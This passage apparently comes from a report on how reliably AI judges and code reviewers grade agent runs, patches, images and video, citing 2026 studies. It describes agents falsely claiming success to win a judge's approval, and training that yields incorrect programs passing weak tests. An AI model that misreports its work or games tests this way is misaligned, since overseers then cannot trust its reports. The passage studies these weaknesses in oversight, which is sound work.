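| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | False positive rate, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | False positive rate, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11% | 69.7% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 14% | 61.6% | 38% |
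| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 20% | 59.2% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31% | 39.4% | 83% |
| A rule that rejects every run | 57% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

On the hard runs, the best judge was no more accurate than a rule that rejects everything, though it recognized 70% of the successes. The average judge was right 52% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, since people also found these runs the hardest to judge. Newer models may do better.

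In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task as a success. They received the text of every step but, by default, only the last five screenshots. Changing the number or choice of screenshots hardly affected overall accuracy. Removing the agent's account of its reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. Judges therefore seem to rely on what the agent wrote, and they can accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. An agent trained with such a judge could earn more reward by making that claim.

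Judges were much worse at grading how well a successful run had followed the user's intent and avoided wasted steps. This matters for preference learning because both runs in a pair may have succeeded.

Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the hand-written checks in existing benchmarks. On desktop tasks, even the best judges disagreed with the checks on roughly a quarter of verdicts. The checks also contain errors, so we can't tell from the disagreement rate how often the judges were wrong.

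### Checking only what the judge reports

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had AI judges review every step of runs by customer-service and data-analysis agents. Three experienced data scientists then checked the errors the judges reported in 225 of the runs, taking about 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 minutes per data-analysis run. *Counsel* cites a figure of about two hours for annotating an agent's work on a single software problem without such help.

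The annotators fully confirmed 49% of the 1,131 errors the judges reported and rejected 25%. In the other 26%, the judge had picked the right step but explained the error badly. Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest judge scored about 88% for locating errors and 65% for its reasoning about them. The annotators agreed well with each other, with an alpha of 0.78 on the runs that all three checked.

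These figures show how far to trust a judge's error reports, but not how many errors it misses, because nobody checked the steps that the judges passed. The only hint comes from the data-analysis runs, where annotators confirmed the location of 48 errors reported by one judge and 34 reported by another, so the second apparently missed at least 14. Errors that every judge missed don't appear in the data. Planting known errors would give a rough estimate of how many there are.

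### When models supply the trusted answers

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used models to label 1,171 pairs of agent runs. Three models scored each run from 1 to 5, and a further review dealt with large disagreements. A model then compared the two runs in each pair directly, and the researchers kept the pair only if this comparison confirmed the earlier preference.

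Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. They agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 across four types of task, but this doesn't measure how often they agreed with the panel. The share of pairs in which people with plenty of time overturned the panel's choice would be more informative.

The best judge picked the panel's preferred run 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best trajectory reward model, which gives each run a single score, did so 69% of the time. Accuracy fell sharply on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), where several judges did worse than guessing. It fell the most for models that had to read both runs at once.

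A judge that noticed something the panel had missed would lose points on this test. Still, some of the mistakes Wang and colleagues describe are clearly real. Judges favored agents that made unnecessary tool calls and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. They also overlooked cases where the user changed the request and the agent carried on with the old plan.

Sun and colleagues also used AI labels to train a small reward model, OS-Shepherd-9B. They kept only runs on which almost all the strong judges agreed, and trained the model on nearly 100,000 of the resulting judgments. Training cut its false positive rate, measured against the human labels, from 40% to 14% on all runs and from 86% to 42% on the hard ones. They estimate that a modest training run for an agent needs 51,200 judgments, which would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

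AI labels can make a lenient judge stricter, but they can't correct an error that all the labeling judges share, because the filter keeps labels the judges agree on. Shared errors also limit voting. A majority vote of three top judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. In 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

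### Plausible but wrong patches

An AI code reviewer can run the program as well as read it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written to fix bugs in the web framework Django. All 90 passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard based mainly on stronger tests. The reviewers had the bug report and the code, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers varied an effort setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

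| Reviewer | False positive rate, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Extra effort helped all three models, although Sonnet's gain may have been due to chance. The reviewers wrongly rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct patches, depending on the setting. Opus at high effort still accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, its review lowers the share of wrong patches among those accepted from about 17% to about 9%.

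Perhaps many of these patches weren't wrong, though. In 32 of the 55 cases, the bug report may not have required the behavior that the stronger test checked. Only six patches clearly failed a test of something the report required, and Opus at high effort accepted just one of those. Across all settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of these reviews they described the defect but still accepted the patch, perhaps because they thought the defect lay outside the request. These reviewers resemble a rater who notices a flaw but doesn't mind it, rather than one who misses it.

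A model also decided what each bug report required, and models coded the reviewers' comments, so these explanations depend on AI judgment too.

Remembering the official fix didn't seem to help Opus judge patches. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, counting only lines it couldn't have copied from the reports. But it accepted wrong patches more often when it could recall the whole fix. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may accept a patch because it resembles the remembered fix, without checking it properly. The bugs whose fixes it recalled may also have been harder to review.

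### Counting fingers and sampling frames

Models still make elementary mistakes about what is in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a set of four versions of a question counted as correct only if a model answered every version correctly four times, their average score was 86%.

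Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, most commonly misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them came with an image and the researchers had selected questions that some model got wrong. It also doesn't measure how often AI judges misjudge pictures, though a judge that miscounts objects may also miscount fingers in a picture it rates. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual reasoning, missing a decisive visual cue was the most common single cause of failure (21% of 8,573 failures).

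More reasoning does little to improve perception. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistent success rose by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 points on visual ones. The models had no tools, so these results don't show whether cropping or enlarging the image would help.

People and models tend to struggle with different things. In the same study, counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models, while models almost always solved the logic puzzles that people found hardest. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. Models can also judge space better than people. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 86% of questions about which objects were near others, compared with 71% for people.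 A person and a model might therefore catch more of each other's mistakes than two models would.

A panel of models is less useful on items that all of them get wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that 16% of its 2,876 items were not solved by any of eight models in three runs. Among counting items, the share was 62%. When the models give different counts, a developer can at least see that there is a problem, but on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a hand looks normal, they can all give the same wrong answer.

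With video, a judge may also never receive the frame that contains the flaw. The metric in *NarrLV*, for example, would usually miss a sixth finger that appears for an eighth of a second. To be sure of receiving a frame that shows it, a judge would need eight evenly spaced frames per second, or 480 for a one-minute video, and would then still have to notice the finger. Sparse sampling is less of a problem for checking continuity. If a coat changes from green to blue between scenes, a judge that receives one frame from each scene can compare the two directly and doesn't have to remember the first.

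### Where a test can replace inspection

When someone can specify in advance what a correct output does, an automated test can check the output without a judge. In the online shop example, a test could apply a $20 voucher to a $15 item and reject any program that produces a negative total. It would check the ten-thousandth program exactly as it checked the first, and nobody would have to understand the code. But someone has to think of testing a voucher worth more than the item, and the test itself has to be correct.

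Automated tests also need inspection, and experts can miss their defects. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that passed a review in 2024, in which three expert engineers checked each candidate problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark.

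In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name absent from the problem description, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. A developer who used these tests as a reward would penalize correct fixes and favor a model that had memorized the official ones. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce such details for some of the problems.

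Tests also let bad code through. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. Training can make this worse. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, training produced incorrect programs that passed the tests raters usually tried.

A project may not want even a correct patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Unlike human programmers, the agents could not revise their work after feedback, so the figure probably understates how useful they could be.

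FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, judges a code change by whether a maintainer would merge it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists the criteria as correctness, the quality of the patch's own tests, staying within scope, style, and following the project's conventions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests and a rubric written by a maintainer determine the grade. Version 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, keeps the merge standard. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison.

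This approach moves the human effort to an earlier stage. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours building each task, enough time for about 35 of the 68-minute expert comparisons in Zhou and colleagues' study. A developer can then grade thousands of attempts at the task, so the effort is worthwhile for problems that many models will attempt many times. If a model applies the rubric, though, the developer again has to find out what that model misses. Most requests to a chatbot or an agent also come up only once, and no maintainer writes a rubric for them.
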